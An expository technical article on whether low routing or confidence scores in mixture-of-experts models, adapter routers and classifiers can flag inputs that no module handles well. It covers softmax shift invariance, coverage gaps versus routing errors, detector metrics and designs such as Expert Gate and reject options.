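# Using low routing or confidence scores to detect inputs a model has not learned to handle

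## Routing scores, confidence scores and what a low one can mean

Machine-learning models learn from examples and then receive inputs that nobody selected in advance. Nearly all of them return an answer to any input, along with a number that expresses confidence in that answer. Many also contain several learned parts, called modules, and a small network, called the router, that scores the modules for each input and picks which ones to run. Recording the confidence and routing scores takes almost no computation, which makes them an attractive warning signal. If the confidence is low, or if no module scores clearly above the rest, the input may be of a kind the model has not learned to handle.

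That inference conflates several things that don't always occur together. A system may give a good answer to an input that looks nothing like its training data, and all of its modules may fail on an ordinary input. Anyone building an alarm has to decide which of these events it should detect, which requires knowing something about where the scores come from.

### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

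The most common modular design is the mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer. A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers, called its hidden state, which it updates through a stack of layers. In an ordinary layer, one feed-forward network transforms every hidden state. An MoE layer has many such networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each token, so the model can have far more parameters without a matching rise in computation. *Variational Routing* (Li and Wicker, 2026) reports that every non-proprietary model in the top fifty of LMArena's text leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, used this design when the paper was written.

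The router works in a few short steps, which Li (2025), in *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, sets out plainly. It stores one learned vector eᵢ for each expert and takes the dot product of that vector with the hidden state u. The results, lᵢ = u · eᵢ, are the routing logits, and they can be any real numbers. A softmax then turns them into gate weights, which are positive and sum to one:

gᵢ = exp(lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ)

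The layer keeps the k experts with the largest weights and rescales those weights so that they again sum to one. It then runs only those experts and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its rescaled weight.

Take a router with four modules and logits of 4, 1, 0 and 0.

| Module | Logit | exp(logit) | Gate weight | Gate weight if all logits are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 54.60 | 0.920 | 0.25 |
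| B | 1 | 2.72 | 0.046 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 1.00 | 0.017 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 1.00 | 0.017 | 0.25 |

Module A gets most of the weight, about 0.92. Routing entropy, H = −Σ gᵢ ln gᵢ, summarizes all the weights in one number. Here it is about 0.36 nats (a nat is the unit of entropy under natural logarithms). When the four logits are equal, each weight is 0.25 and the entropy is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, the maximum for four modules. A detector built on routing would flag inputs with a low top weight or a high entropy. However, softmax weights depend only on the differences between logits, so the detector can miss an input that all four modules fit badly.

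The score depends on where in this sequence a builder records it. With k = 2, the router in the example runs A and B with rescaled weights of 0.95 and 0.05. If the logits are all equal, the router has to break a tie, and the two chosen experts get 0.5 each. With k = 1, the rescaled weight is 1 for every input. Li notes that many implementations pick the top experts directly from the logits and apply the softmax only to those. This selects the same experts, but a builder who logs only the resulting weights loses the information in the discarded logits.

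Real routers are also much larger than the example. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, list the dimensions of four open models. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers with 128 experts each, of which 8 run per token, and GPT-OSS-20B has 24 layers with 32 experts each, of which 4 run. A prompt of 500 tokens therefore produces 24,000 sets of gate weights in the Qwen model. To give the prompt a single routing score, someone has to choose which average or extreme over these sets to use.

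Collections of separately trained adapters follow much the same pattern. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter is a small set of extra matrices that a developer trains for one task and adds to a frozen language model. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that needs no training of its own. It turns the query into an embedding, a numerical summary of its meaning, and measures how similar this is to the embedding of each known task. A softmax converts the similarities of the closest tasks into weights, which the system uses to blend the outputs of the matching adapters, a method called soft routing.

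Routers for whole models usually do hard routing, which means they send each query to only one model. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which a predictor estimates from the query alone how likely each model is to answer correctly, and the query goes to the model with the highest estimate. Unlike gate weights, these estimates need not sum to one, so they can all be low at once, and a detector could use that.

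### Output confidence, and three ways to measure a score

Output confidence is a score taken from the final prediction instead of the router. An image classifier with ten classes uses a softmax to give each class a probability, and its confidence is usually the largest of the ten. A language model computes a probability for each token it produces, and a builder can average these over an answer. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the largest softmax probability as a simple baseline for later detectors to improve on.

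The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counted as half. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average. If three unfamiliar inputs have suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two familiar ones have scores of 0.5 and 0.2, the unfamiliar input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

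AUROC does not require choosing a threshold, but a working detector does. FPR95 sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then reports the share of unfamiliar inputs it also accepts; a lower share is better. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) defines it this way under the name "FPR at 95% TPR", with familiar images as the positive class. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) notes that some studies instead set the threshold to catch 95% of unfamiliar inputs and report the share of familiar inputs that are also rejected. Both figures can appear under the same name, so comparing results requires checking which one each table reports.

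A model is calibrated if its confidence values match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. This is independent of how well confidence ranks inputs. Halving every confidence value from a calibrated model leaves its AUROC unchanged, because the order of the inputs stays the same, but the model is no longer calibrated. Calibration describes averages over a population of inputs, so a model that is calibrated on familiar test data may not be calibrated on inputs from elsewhere, which matters to anyone building an alarm.

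### Three events behind a low score

Hendrycks and Gimpel separated two problems: predicting whether a classifier will get an example wrong, and predicting whether the example comes from a different distribution than the training data. An input from a different distribution is called out-of-distribution (OOD), or unfamiliar. A system with several modules can also have a coverage gap, a kind of input that none of its modules handles acceptably. So a low score might mean that the input is OOD, that no module covers it, or that the answer is wrong, and any one of these can be true without the other two.

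A library of adapters often handles unfamiliar inputs fairly well. Dhasade and colleagues used 48 language tasks, each with its own trained adapter. To simulate a new task, they removed the task and its adapter from the router's catalogue and let the system blend the remaining adapters. The system still averaged 88.4% of the matching adapter's score on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 86.8% on the 13-billion-parameter version, though individual tasks could fall well below these averages.

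A coverage gap can occur even when the input is familiar and the answer is right. Suppose a module's performance is acceptable if it solves a problem in at least eight of ten attempts. A geometry problem that the best module solves in only three of ten attempts is then uncovered, even if the training data contains many problems like it. The user receives only one attempt, which may be one of the successes. Because language models usually sample their outputs at random, a user who sees one good answer learns little about whether the next will be good.

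A wrong answer can also occur alone, for example when the router sends an ordinary query to one model although another in the pool would have answered it correctly.

Scores can also fall when none of the three events has happened, because the input itself is ambiguous. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) uses the common example of a handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 to explain aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data and can't be removed by adding training examples. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data and shrinks as data are added. A sensible classifier gives the ambiguous digit a confidence near one half. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) added many such digits to a standard collection to build a dataset called Dirty-MNIST. Softmax entropy (the entropy of the output probabilities)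 was high for the ambiguous digits. For pictures of clothing, which the model had never seen, it ranged from low to high and varied between models trained on the same data. A threshold on entropy would therefore have flagged many familiar digits and missed some of the clothing.

A routing score can also be low because two modules have learned overlapping skills and split the weight between them, since both suit the input. *Certain Head, Uncertain Tail* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) averaged the router scores of Qwen3-30B-A3B over all layers and tokens on two sets of hard science and mathematics questions. The average score fell by more than 3.9 percentage points from the first-ranked expert to the fifth, and by less than 1.5 points over the next 27 ranks. Running only half the usual number of experts barely changed the accuracy of the model's single best answer. Much of the evenness in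 that router's weights therefore reflects choices that matter little to the answer, and an entropy that would suggest a problem in a router with four modules may be normal for this one.

### A test for a coverage gap

We can test whether any module covers an input by running every module on it and comparing the best result with a standard set beforehand. If the best result falls short, the input lies in a coverage gap. If the best result meets the standard but the router chose a module whose result does not, the fault is a routing error. Better routing can fix a routing error, but a coverage gap requires a new module or a refusal to answer.

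Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, supply the notation. Let pₘ(x) be the probability that module m answers input x correctly, and let τ be the required success rate. The input is covered when the largest pₘ(x) is at least τ. An imaginary selector that always picks the module with the largest pₘ(x) is called an oracle, and no real router that picks one module per input can achieve higher coverage. Let D be the share of inputs on which some modules meet the standard and others do not, and let e be the share of those on which the router picks a module that fails. Then:

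coverage of the oracle − coverage of the router = D × e

Everything on the right is routing error. What the oracle itself leaves uncovered is the coverage gap.

The main practical difficulty is that pₘ(x) is unknown and has to be estimated from a limited number of attempts. Taking the highest of several estimates favours lucky ones. For example, five modules might each solve a problem 5% of the time when the standard is 10%. If each module gets 16 attempts, it passes by succeeding at least twice, which has a probability of about 0.19. The chance that at least one of the five passes is about 0.65, so the test would usually misclassify the problem as covered.

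Cakiroglu and colleagues found the same effect in real models. They trained five copies of a vision-language model that differed only in their random seed, and tested them on 240 geometry problems, collecting 16 answers to each problem from each copy. At a standard of 10%, the apparent oracle covered 11.3 percentage points more problems than the best single copy. They then shuffled the recorded successes and failures among the copies within each problem, which destroys any real specialisation. The advantage still averaged 9.6 points. When they instead chose the best copy on half of the answers and scored it on the other half, the advantage shrank to 2 points. Splitting the answers this way takes little extra work, and a coverage test that relies on random outputs should include something like it. They could not rule out small real differences between the copies.

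A related mistake is to count an input as covered if any module's recorded output was right. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (2026) shows that the models' success rates alone do not determine the chance that at least one of them is right. If two models each succeed half the time, that chance can be anywhere from 0.5, when they succeed on the same occasions, to 1, when they succeed on opposite ones. A system that must commit to one model has a 0.5 chance of being right regardless.

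When soft routing blends several modules, a test that runs them one at a time can show a gap that the blended system does not have. In the adapter experiment of Dhasade and colleagues, the closest adapter alone reached 81.8% of the matching adapter's score on an unfamiliar task with the 7-billion-parameter model, while a blend of three reached 88.4%. An MoE model has too many blends to test them all, since a single Qwen3 layer offers about 1.4 trillion ways to choose 8 experts from 128. Finding a route that works shows that the model can handle a token, but a failed search does not rule out a working route among those not tried.

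When a router sends a query to one of several models and the answer is wrong, either another model would have answered correctly (a routing error) or none would have (a coverage gap). Lu and colleagues compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, one of which, Nine-by-30k, records whether each of nine models answered each query correctly. On that benchmark, the best routers reached about 68.4% accuracy, while at least one model was right on 82.7% of queries. Out of 1,000 test queries, that is roughly 684 right answers, 143 routing errors, and 173 queries that no model answered correctly. Labels based on a majority of ten samples lowered the 82.7% figure only to 81.7%, so luck explains little of the split. The test queries came from the same collection as the training queries, so the coverage gap was sizeable even on familiar inputs. A detector that treated every wrong answer as a coverage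 gap would have misclassified almost half of them.

The same study gives a reason to doubt that a router's scores carry much information about the individual query. Routers chose the models that were strongest overall about as often on queries that few models could solve as on the rest. When one model answered a query correctly and another did not, a simple nearest-neighbour router on Nine-by-30k scored the correct model higher only 66.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ten times more training data, larger encoders and full fine-tuning together raised the accuracy of eight routers by an average of 1.24 percentage points. Lu and colleagues conclude that routers learn which models are good in general but very little about which model suits a particular query.

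Adding modules shifts failures from inputs that no module can handle to inputs where a module has the right answer but the router doesn't pick it. In *OrchSLM* (2026), a study of pools of small language models, the share of questions that at least one model answered correctly kept rising as the pool grew, but accuracy after routing typically peaked at three or four models. The extra models added right answers but also consistent wrong ones, which made the right ones harder to pick out. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) cautions that even if twenty routers fail on such cases, this doesn't prove that a router with a better signal would fail too.

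Routing errors also occur inside a single MoE model. Yoon and colleagues took correct solutions to hard mathematics problems and, at each token, replaced the router's choice in the last MoE layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B with 32 alternative sets of eight experts. On most tokens the choice hardly mattered. On the 6.9% of tokens where the alternatives gave the correct continuation an average probability of 50% or less, the router's own choice gave it 40.2% and the best alternative gave it 60.6%. The router's choice was the best of the 33 on only 0.8% of these tokens, less often than a random pick would be. Picking the best of 33 after the fact overstates the alternatives' advantage, and a correct solution may contain tokens that were right by luck. But retraining only the last router, less than 0.001% of the model's parameters, produced a small improvement on competition mathematics. Routing errors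 thus cause some of the low confidence that seems to come from a limit of the experts' ability.

### Judging a monitor by the errors it stops

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022, presented at AAAI 2023), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue that a runtime monitor, a component that rejects unsafe predictions while a system operates, should be judged by the wrong predictions it stops rather than by whether it detects novel inputs. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it answers correctly, and call all other inputs out-of-model-scope. In a system with several modules, an input is covered if at least one module answers it correctly. The system's scope is smaller than the set of covered inputs if the router sends some of them to modules that answer them incorrectly.

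One of their arguments is that novelty has no clear boundary. They brightened photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as the brightness increased. No step marks the point where the images become out-of-distribution. The classifier still correctly labelled a picture of a cat at the brightest setting, so a detector that rejected the picture would have discarded a correct answer. Correctness is easy to check on any labelled dataset, and it is what the system's operator cares about.

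Guérin and colleagues tested how well a perfect novelty detector would catch a classifier's errors. They combined three image datasets, nine kinds of unfamiliar input for each dataset and two network designs, which gave 54 scenarios. The unfamiliar inputs were images of new classes, images altered by brightness, blur or pixelation, and adversarial attacks (images changed on purpose to cause errors). Because the researchers knew the origin of every image, they could simulate a detector that rejects all unfamiliar images and no others. The classifier is bound to get every image of a new class wrong, so this detector catches all of those errors. But it also accepts the familiar images that the classifier gets wrong, so the median share of errors it caught in the new-class scenarios was below 93%. It did worse on altered images and attacks, where it also rejected many images that the classifier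 got right.

That figure may overstate how much novelty detection helps, because it depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. In a stream of 10,000 pictures of which only 100 show something outside the ten classes, a classifier with 93.7% accuracy makes about 624 errors on the familiar pictures. The perfect detector stops the 100 errors on new classes but none of the 624, so it catches 14% of the total.

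The ranking of six real monitors across the 54 scenarios also depended on whether the target was classifier errors or unfamiliar (OOD) images. A method called Outside-the-Box, which rejects images whose internal features fall outside the range seen in training, clearly caught the largest share of errors but had no such lead in spotting unfamiliar images. A team that chose its monitor from OOD results could easily pick the wrong one for catching errors. The target also affects how to build a monitor. Fitting Outside-the-Box only to training images that the classifier got right raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of rejections that were justified stayed at 68%.

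The study covers only the classification of small images. For monitors that need a threshold, it used the one that best balanced errors caught against justified rejections, which a builder cannot find without labelled errors. These choices hardly affect the central result, that a monitor with perfect knowledge of novelty still misses many errors, and later work on monitoring has taken up the idea. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses misclassification as its target. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which concerns aircraft landing by camera, widens the scope to inputs on which the model is "acceptably accurate". The wider version fits modular systems better because it allows the stated standard that a coverage test needs.

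Some changes to an input remove the information that the task depends on, and *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that a detector should flag these even if the set of possible labels stays the same. A model may answer with high confidence although nothing in the image supports the answer. If the answer happens to be right, a monitor judged only by whether it catches errors gets no credit for flagging the input. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) responds to this kind of case by redefining scope. An input is in scope only if the network's internal representation contains the features on which its output has been shown to rely. Otherwise, the system should discard the prediction, however confident it is.

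A builder may not have to choose between detecting novelty and detecting error. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, evaluate the two together and let a classifier use a separate score for each. On a standard benchmark, classifiers that used both scores were substantially more reliable than those that used any single score. The OOD-based methods helped most when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training data and only marginally when they were close to it. A person reviewing the system would also be least likely to notice the close ones, so a novelty score adds least on the inputs where an independent check would be most useful.

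## Choosing a score that can show no module fits

A detector for coverage gaps needs a score that changes when every module fits the input poorly. Gate weights are the easiest routing score to record, but they lack this property because they depend only on the differences between the logits.

### Why gate weights are relative

Softmax gate weights are shift invariant, meaning they stay the same when the same constant c is added to every routing logit. Since exp(lᵢ + c) = exp(c) · exp(lᵢ), the numerator and denominator of each weight are both multiplied by exp(c), which cancels. The router in the earlier example had logits of 4, 1, 0 and 0. Subtracting ten from each gives −6, −9, −10 and −10. If a higher logit means a better fit, all four modules now fit far worse, but the gate weights are identical.

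| Score | Logits 4, 1, 0, 0 | Logits −6, −9, −10, −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest gate weight | 0.920 | 0.920 |
| Routing entropy (nats) | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Largest raw logit | 4 | −6 |
| Log-sum-exp of the logits | 4.08 | −5.92 |
| Largest sigmoid gate | 0.982 | 0.002 |

Log-sum-exp, ln Σ exp(lᵢ), is a smooth version of the maximum. A sigmoid gate maps each logit separately to a number between 0 and 1, using σ(l) = 1 / (1 + exp(−l)), so all the gates can be low at once.

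The selection step then picks modules even when none of them fits. In OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.nn.moe.router*, part of a library for training language models, the router takes the k highest-scoring modules however low their scores are, and has no branch for rejecting a token. The same happens in systems that combine several kinds of data, such as images and text. When one kind is missing, *SimMLM* (2025) sets the gate value of the module for that kind to minus infinity, and the weights of the remaining modules still sum to 1. If only one kind of data is left, its module gets a weight of 1 even if the data are useless.

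### Whether raw logits measure fit

Recording the logits before the softmax may not reveal when no module fits, because training may never have given their overall level a meaning. The logits affect the layer's output only through the gate weights, which don't change when the same constant is added to every logit. The training loss therefore doesn't change either, and its gradients with respect to the logits sum to zero.

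In a linear router, adding the same vector v to every expert's routing vector eᵢ shifts all the logits for an input u by v · u. This shift varies between inputs but never changes the gate weights. Two routers can therefore give every input the same gate weights and yet rank inputs by largest logit in completely different orders.

The average level of the logits depends on the router's starting weights and the optimizer. OLMo-core draws the initial router weights at random with a standard deviation of 0.02 and adds no bias term. With 64 experts and hidden states of 2,048 numbers of typical size one, the average of the 64 logits starts with a magnitude of around 0.1. Plain gradient descent on a softmax loss never changes the average routing vector, so the average logit would stay near zero. A set like −6, −9, −10 and −10 could not occur, and the largest logit would measure only how far the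 top module's logit is above the average. Common optimizers rescale each parameter's gradient separately, which can shift the average unintentionally.

The signal that trains the router is also relative. *Input Domain Aware MoE* (Hua, Cao and colleagues, 2025) derives the update to an expert's routing vector and shows that it depends on how much the expert helped compared with the average of the experts that ran. An expert that does badly on an input can still attract similar inputs if the others that ran did worse. Yoon and colleagues point out that unselected experts contribute neither outputs nor scores, so the loss on a token carries no information about how they would have done.

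A router z-loss, a common addition that OLMo-core supports, does constrain the level of the logits. It penalizes the square of their log-sum-exp to keep them from growing too large. This pulls the log-sum-exp towards zero on every training token, including those the model handles badly. A value far from zero on a new input might then indicate that the input is unusual, but it would not measure how well any module fits.

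Image classifiers offer a rough check, because developers train their class logits through a softmax too. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares scores for a classifier built on DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model. The familiar images came from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K and the unfamiliar ones from four other collections. Averaged over the four, FPR95 was 46.1% for the highest softmax probability, 46.2% for the largest logit and 52.3% for log-sum-exp, which this literature calls energy. With CLIP, another pretrained model, the raw logits did somewhat better. FPR95 was 59.9% for the softmax probability, 53.4% for the largest logit and 56.6% for energy. Recording raw logits takes few resources, but a builder can't assume that they contain useful information that the softmax removed.

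### What counts as a normal entropy

A builder who uses routing entropy needs to know its value on ordinary inputs, and training methods affect this value strongly. Left alone, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Those experts get more training, improve, and attract still more tokens. Developers counter this with a load-balancing loss, whose standard form appears in *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026):

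loss = α · N · Σᵢ fᵢ · Pᵢ

Here N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ is that expert's average gate weight over the batch, and α sets the strength. According to *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026), this is still the dominant approach for large sparse models, including DeepSeek and OLMoE.

Two papers disagree about what the loss does to the weights of a single input. *Towards a Unified Theory of MoE* (2026) shows that minimizing it evens out the average over a batch, and warns that forcing each input's weights to be even would make the router uninformative. *MoETTA* (2025) states that, with one expert per input, the loss reaches its minimum only if every input has even weights. A counterexample is four inputs that each put all their weight on a different one of four experts. Every fᵢ and Pᵢ is then 1/4, so N · Σ fᵢPᵢ is 1, the same as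 for perfectly even weights, even though the routing entropy of each input is zero.

The balancing loss seems to produce flat routing, even though it permits sharp routing. The share fᵢ is a count and has no gradient, so the loss works only by lowering the gate weights of busy experts. Hua and colleagues argue that this pushes tokens towards the boundaries between experts, where the weights are nearly even. They built a vision-language model whose router is a mixture of Gaussian distributions, fitted to the inputs separately from the task. Its routing entropy was 1.20 to 1.23, compared with 1.96 to 1.98 for MoE-LLaVA, which has a conventional router. MoE-LLaVA normally has four experts, so if these figures are in bits, the maximum is 2, and an unfamiliar input could hardly raise the conventional router's entropy above its level on ordinary inputs. The two routers differ in more than the balancing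 loss, though, so the loss may account for only part of the gap.

Some newer models balance the load across experts without an extra loss. In OLMo-core's version, each expert has a bias that rises a little after a batch in which the expert received fewer tokens than average and falls after a batch in which it received more. The bias affects which experts run but not the weights of their outputs. A token may therefore go to an expert with a modest score because the higher-scoring expert received too many tokens during training. A builder should log the unbiased scores of all the experts, since a low weight on the chosen one may come from the bias rather than the input.

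Entropy also depends on the number of modules, N. Its maximum, ln N, rises from 1.39 nats for 4 modules to 4.85 for 128. Dividing by ln N scales entropy to between 0 and 1 but does not make it comparable across routers. With logits of 4, 1, 0 and 0, the scaled entropy is 0.26. Adding 124 modules with logits of 0 lowers the top weight from 0.92 to 0.30 and raises the scaled entropy to 0.83, although the best module's logit is still 3 above the next highest. An entropy threshold therefore has to be set using familiar inputs to the same router, and preferably to the same layer.

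### The candidate scores

| Score | Formula | Extra cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest gate weight | max gᵢ | None | All modules fitting badly by a similar amount |
| Routing entropy | −Σ gᵢ ln gᵢ | None | The same; also high when modules overlap |
| Largest raw logit | max lᵢ | None | Level may be arbitrary |
| Log-sum-exp | ln Σ exp(lᵢ) | None | Level may be arbitrary; a z-loss holds it near zero |
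| Independent sigmoid gates | max σ(lᵢ) | None if built in, otherwise retraining | Depends on what the gates learned to predict |
| Disagreement among modules | 1 − average similarity of outputs | Running several modules | Shared mistakes |
| Distance to training features | Distance to the k-th nearest stored example | Storage and a search | Familiar inputs that no module can solve |
| Reconstruction error per module | minᵢ ‖x − rᵢ(x)‖ | One small network per module | New inputs that are easy to reconstruct |

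The last four scores in the table bring in outside information, and each raises questions of its own.

Disagreement is easiest to interpret when each module produces a complete answer. *CLoE* (2026), a method for outlining regions in images when some kinds of image are missing, computes for each expert m the average similarity between its prediction and those of the others:

uₘ = (1 / (|A| − 1)) · Σₖ S(pₘ, pₖ)

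The sum runs over the other available experts, |A| is the number available, and S measures similarity. A small network turns this value, and a similar one for a region of the image, into a logit, and a softmax over the experts gives the fusion weights. The softmax removes the overall level of agreement, which a detector needs. Three experts each get a weight of one third whether they all agree completely or all disagree equally, so a builder should record uₘ itself. Even then, experts that learned from the same data may agree on a wrong answer.

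Disagreement between experts is harder to interpret inside an MoE layer. The layer sums their outputs, so large differences between them may be normal. A builder can instead vary the routing and measure how much the final prediction changes. Li and Wicker tested this approach on unfamiliar inputs.

A score based on distance to training features doesn't use the modules' outputs. The builder stores a feature vector for each training example and measures the distance from a new input's vector to its k-th nearest stored vector. In the DINOv2 comparison by Zhao and colleagues, this score had an average FPR95 of 28.3%, far better than the three scores based on logits. But it measures novelty, so it misses coverage gaps on familiar kinds of input.

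Some routers already compute distances. A Gaussian gate gives each expert a learned centre cᵢ and uses −‖h − cᵢ‖² as its logit for a hidden state h. Expanding the square gives −‖h‖² + 2h · cᵢ − ‖cᵢ‖², and the first term cancels in the softmax because it is the same for every expert. Training through the softmax therefore rewards centres that separate the inputs, even if they are far from the data, so the distance may not show how well an expert fits an input. The Gaussian mixture of Hua and colleagues is a better starting point because they fitted it to the input distribution. Its routing weights still sum to one, but the same model assigns each input an overall density, which a detector could use.

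### Expert Gate and its reconstruction errors

*Expert Gate* (Aljundi, Chakravarty and Tuytelaars, 2016) gives each module its own way of recognizing inputs. The system learns image-classification tasks one after another without keeping the old training data. For each task, it trains an expert network and a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. The autoencoder has only 100 hidden units, so it learns to rebuild the kinds of image found in its own task. When a new image arrives, the system runs all the autoencoders and loads only the expert whose autoencoder has the smallest reconstruction error. This saves considerable memory, because an autoencoder takes about 28 megabytes and an expert about 220.

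All the autoencoders need the same preprocessing for their errors to be comparable. In *Continual Learning in Neural Networks*, Aljundi (2019) explains that standardizing each autoencoder's inputs with its own task's statistics would put the errors on different scales, so the system uses ImageNet's statistics throughout. She also describes the reconstruction error as an energy that is low for inputs similar to the training data and high otherwise. Such a score could show that no module fits.

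Expert Gate then passes the errors through a softmax:

pᵢ = exp(−errorᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(−errorⱼ / t), with t = 2

Errors of 2, 6 and 8 give confidences of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and so do errors of 102, 106 and 108. The system uses its threshold on these confidences only to run additional experts on images that seem to belong to several tasks, so no setting of the threshold can reject an image that all the autoencoders rebuild badly. At a threshold of 0.1, 3.7% of test images went to more than one expert, and average accuracy rose from 67.3% to 68.2%.

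Expert Gate chose the right expert for 99.2% of test images with three tasks and 97.6% with six. A classifier with access to all six tasks' data at once reached 97.8%. Aljundi and colleagues also tried running every expert and keeping the most confident answer. Average accuracy was 48.7%, and on recognizing human actions it was 8.2%, compared with 49.5% for Expert Gate. Output confidences from separately trained modules therefore seem to be a poor guide to which module fits. However, every test image belonged to one of the learned tasks, so these results don't show how high the reconstruction errors would be for an image that belongs to none.

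Adapting the system to reject inputs would take little work. The builder would keep the smallest raw error and compare it with the errors the same autoencoder makes on held-out images from its own task. Expert Gate already makes a similar comparison between whole datasets. When a new task arrives, it measures how much worse an old autoencoder rebuilds the new images than a freshly trained one does, and uses the result to decide how to transfer knowledge from the old expert.

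Reconstruction error can fail badly, though. *Anomaly Detection by Recombining Gated Unsupervised Experts* (Schulze, Sperl and Böttinger, 2020) trained an ordinary autoencoder on handwritten letters from A to M, with 1% of other letters mixed in, and used its error to detect letters from N to Z. The AUROC was 0.53, barely above chance. The autoencoder had presumably learned strokes and curves that also let it reconstruct the other thirteen letters.

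### Giving the router an outlet for "none of these"

A softmax can show that no module fits if one of its options is "none". Suppose the router in the example has a fifth logit, fixed at 0, for rejecting the input. When the module logits are 4, 1, 0 and 0, the reject option gets a weight of 0.02. When the module logits are −6, −9, −10 and −10, it gets 0.997. The fifth logit gives the other four a reference point they would otherwise lack. This helps only if the router has been trained to produce module logits below 0 on inputs that no module handles, which requires examples of such inputs in the training data.

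Schulze and colleagues built a detector of this kind, called ARGUE. It has a separate autoencoder path for each group of normal data, and an alarm network that reads the internal activations of each path and gives it an anomaly score yⱼ between 0 and 1. A gate assigns weights pⱼ to the paths, plus one further weight for an outlet that marks the input as anomalous directly:

anomaly score = Σⱼ pⱼ · yⱼ + p(outlet)

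Random noise served as the counterexamples, and the training target for noise put all the gate's weight on the outlet. The researchers then tested the gate on real anomalies, using handwritten digits from 0 to 4 as normal data and 5 to 9 as anomalies. The gate often used the outlet for these anomalies if the training data also included up to 100 labelled ones. With noise as the only counterexample, it mostly chose one of the five normal paths instead, because the outlet had learned to recognize noise, which looks nothing like an unfamiliar digit.

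The detector still performed well overall without labelled anomalies, with an AUROC of 0.98 on the digits and 0.90 on the letters on which the ordinary autoencoder had failed. The alarm network detected the anomalies that the outlet was meant to catch. Anyone who adds a "none" option to a router should therefore check how much weight it gets on realistic unfamiliar inputs, since the detector can perform well overall even if that option is never used.

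### Experts with a class for outsiders

Zhao and colleagues give each expert a "none" option. Their Mixture of Feature Experts (MoFE) replaces the last block of a pretrained vision model with several copies, each specializing in a cluster of classes. They start with clusters from WordNet, a database of word meanings, then adjust them to group classes with similar image features. The router learns to predict an image's cluster and sends the image to one expert. An expert with Q classes in its cluster trains on Q + 1 labels, the last of which covers images from all the other clusters. Training uses equal numbers of images from inside and outside the expert's cluster.

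The system does not check whether every expert assigns an input to its extra class, although this looks like a direct test for a coverage gap because such an input would fit no expert. It runs a single expert and, in the DINOv2 version, scores the input by the distance from the resulting features to those of training images. The score does not use the router's weights either. The outsiders in training are also ordinary ImageNet pictures, so an expert learns to separate its own classes from other familiar ones and is never trained on an image that is foreign to the whole system.

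The experts did improve the features. In an ablation on ImageNet-1K, average FPR95 fell from 29.27% with the plain pretrained features to 22.59% with MoFE, and to 17.01% with the addition of a new way of blending training images. Clusters based on WordNet alone gave 25.63%, and clusters based on features alone gave 26.34%. The gain grew with the number of clusters up to seven and then levelled off. The main results table lists the same baseline at 28.34%, and the full method's results on the four collections average 15.8% rather than the stated 17.01%, but these discrepancies are small compared with the improvement. The main ablations all keep the extra class, so its contribution is unclear.

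### Null experts and sigmoid gates in language models

Some recent language models include null experts, which return nothing or pass the token along unchanged. Developers add them to save computation, not to catch unfamiliar inputs. The router learns to use a null expert where further processing would not improve the prediction enough to justify the extra computation. This can happen because the token is easy, so a high null weight may be a sign that the model handles the input well. *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes other routers that vary the number of active experts with the input, and it also treats that number as a way to control capacity.

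A token can also go without an expert because of congestion. *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes the usual cap on how many tokens an expert accepts. With 1,000 tokens, eight experts, two choices per token and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert takes at most 313 tokens, and the layer skips the rest. Whether an expert accepts a particular token therefore depends on the other tokens in the batch. When the experts choose the tokens instead, each expert processes the same number, but Hua and colleagues note that coverage of the tokens can be uneven. Counting tokens without an expert as unfamiliar would mostly measure congestion.

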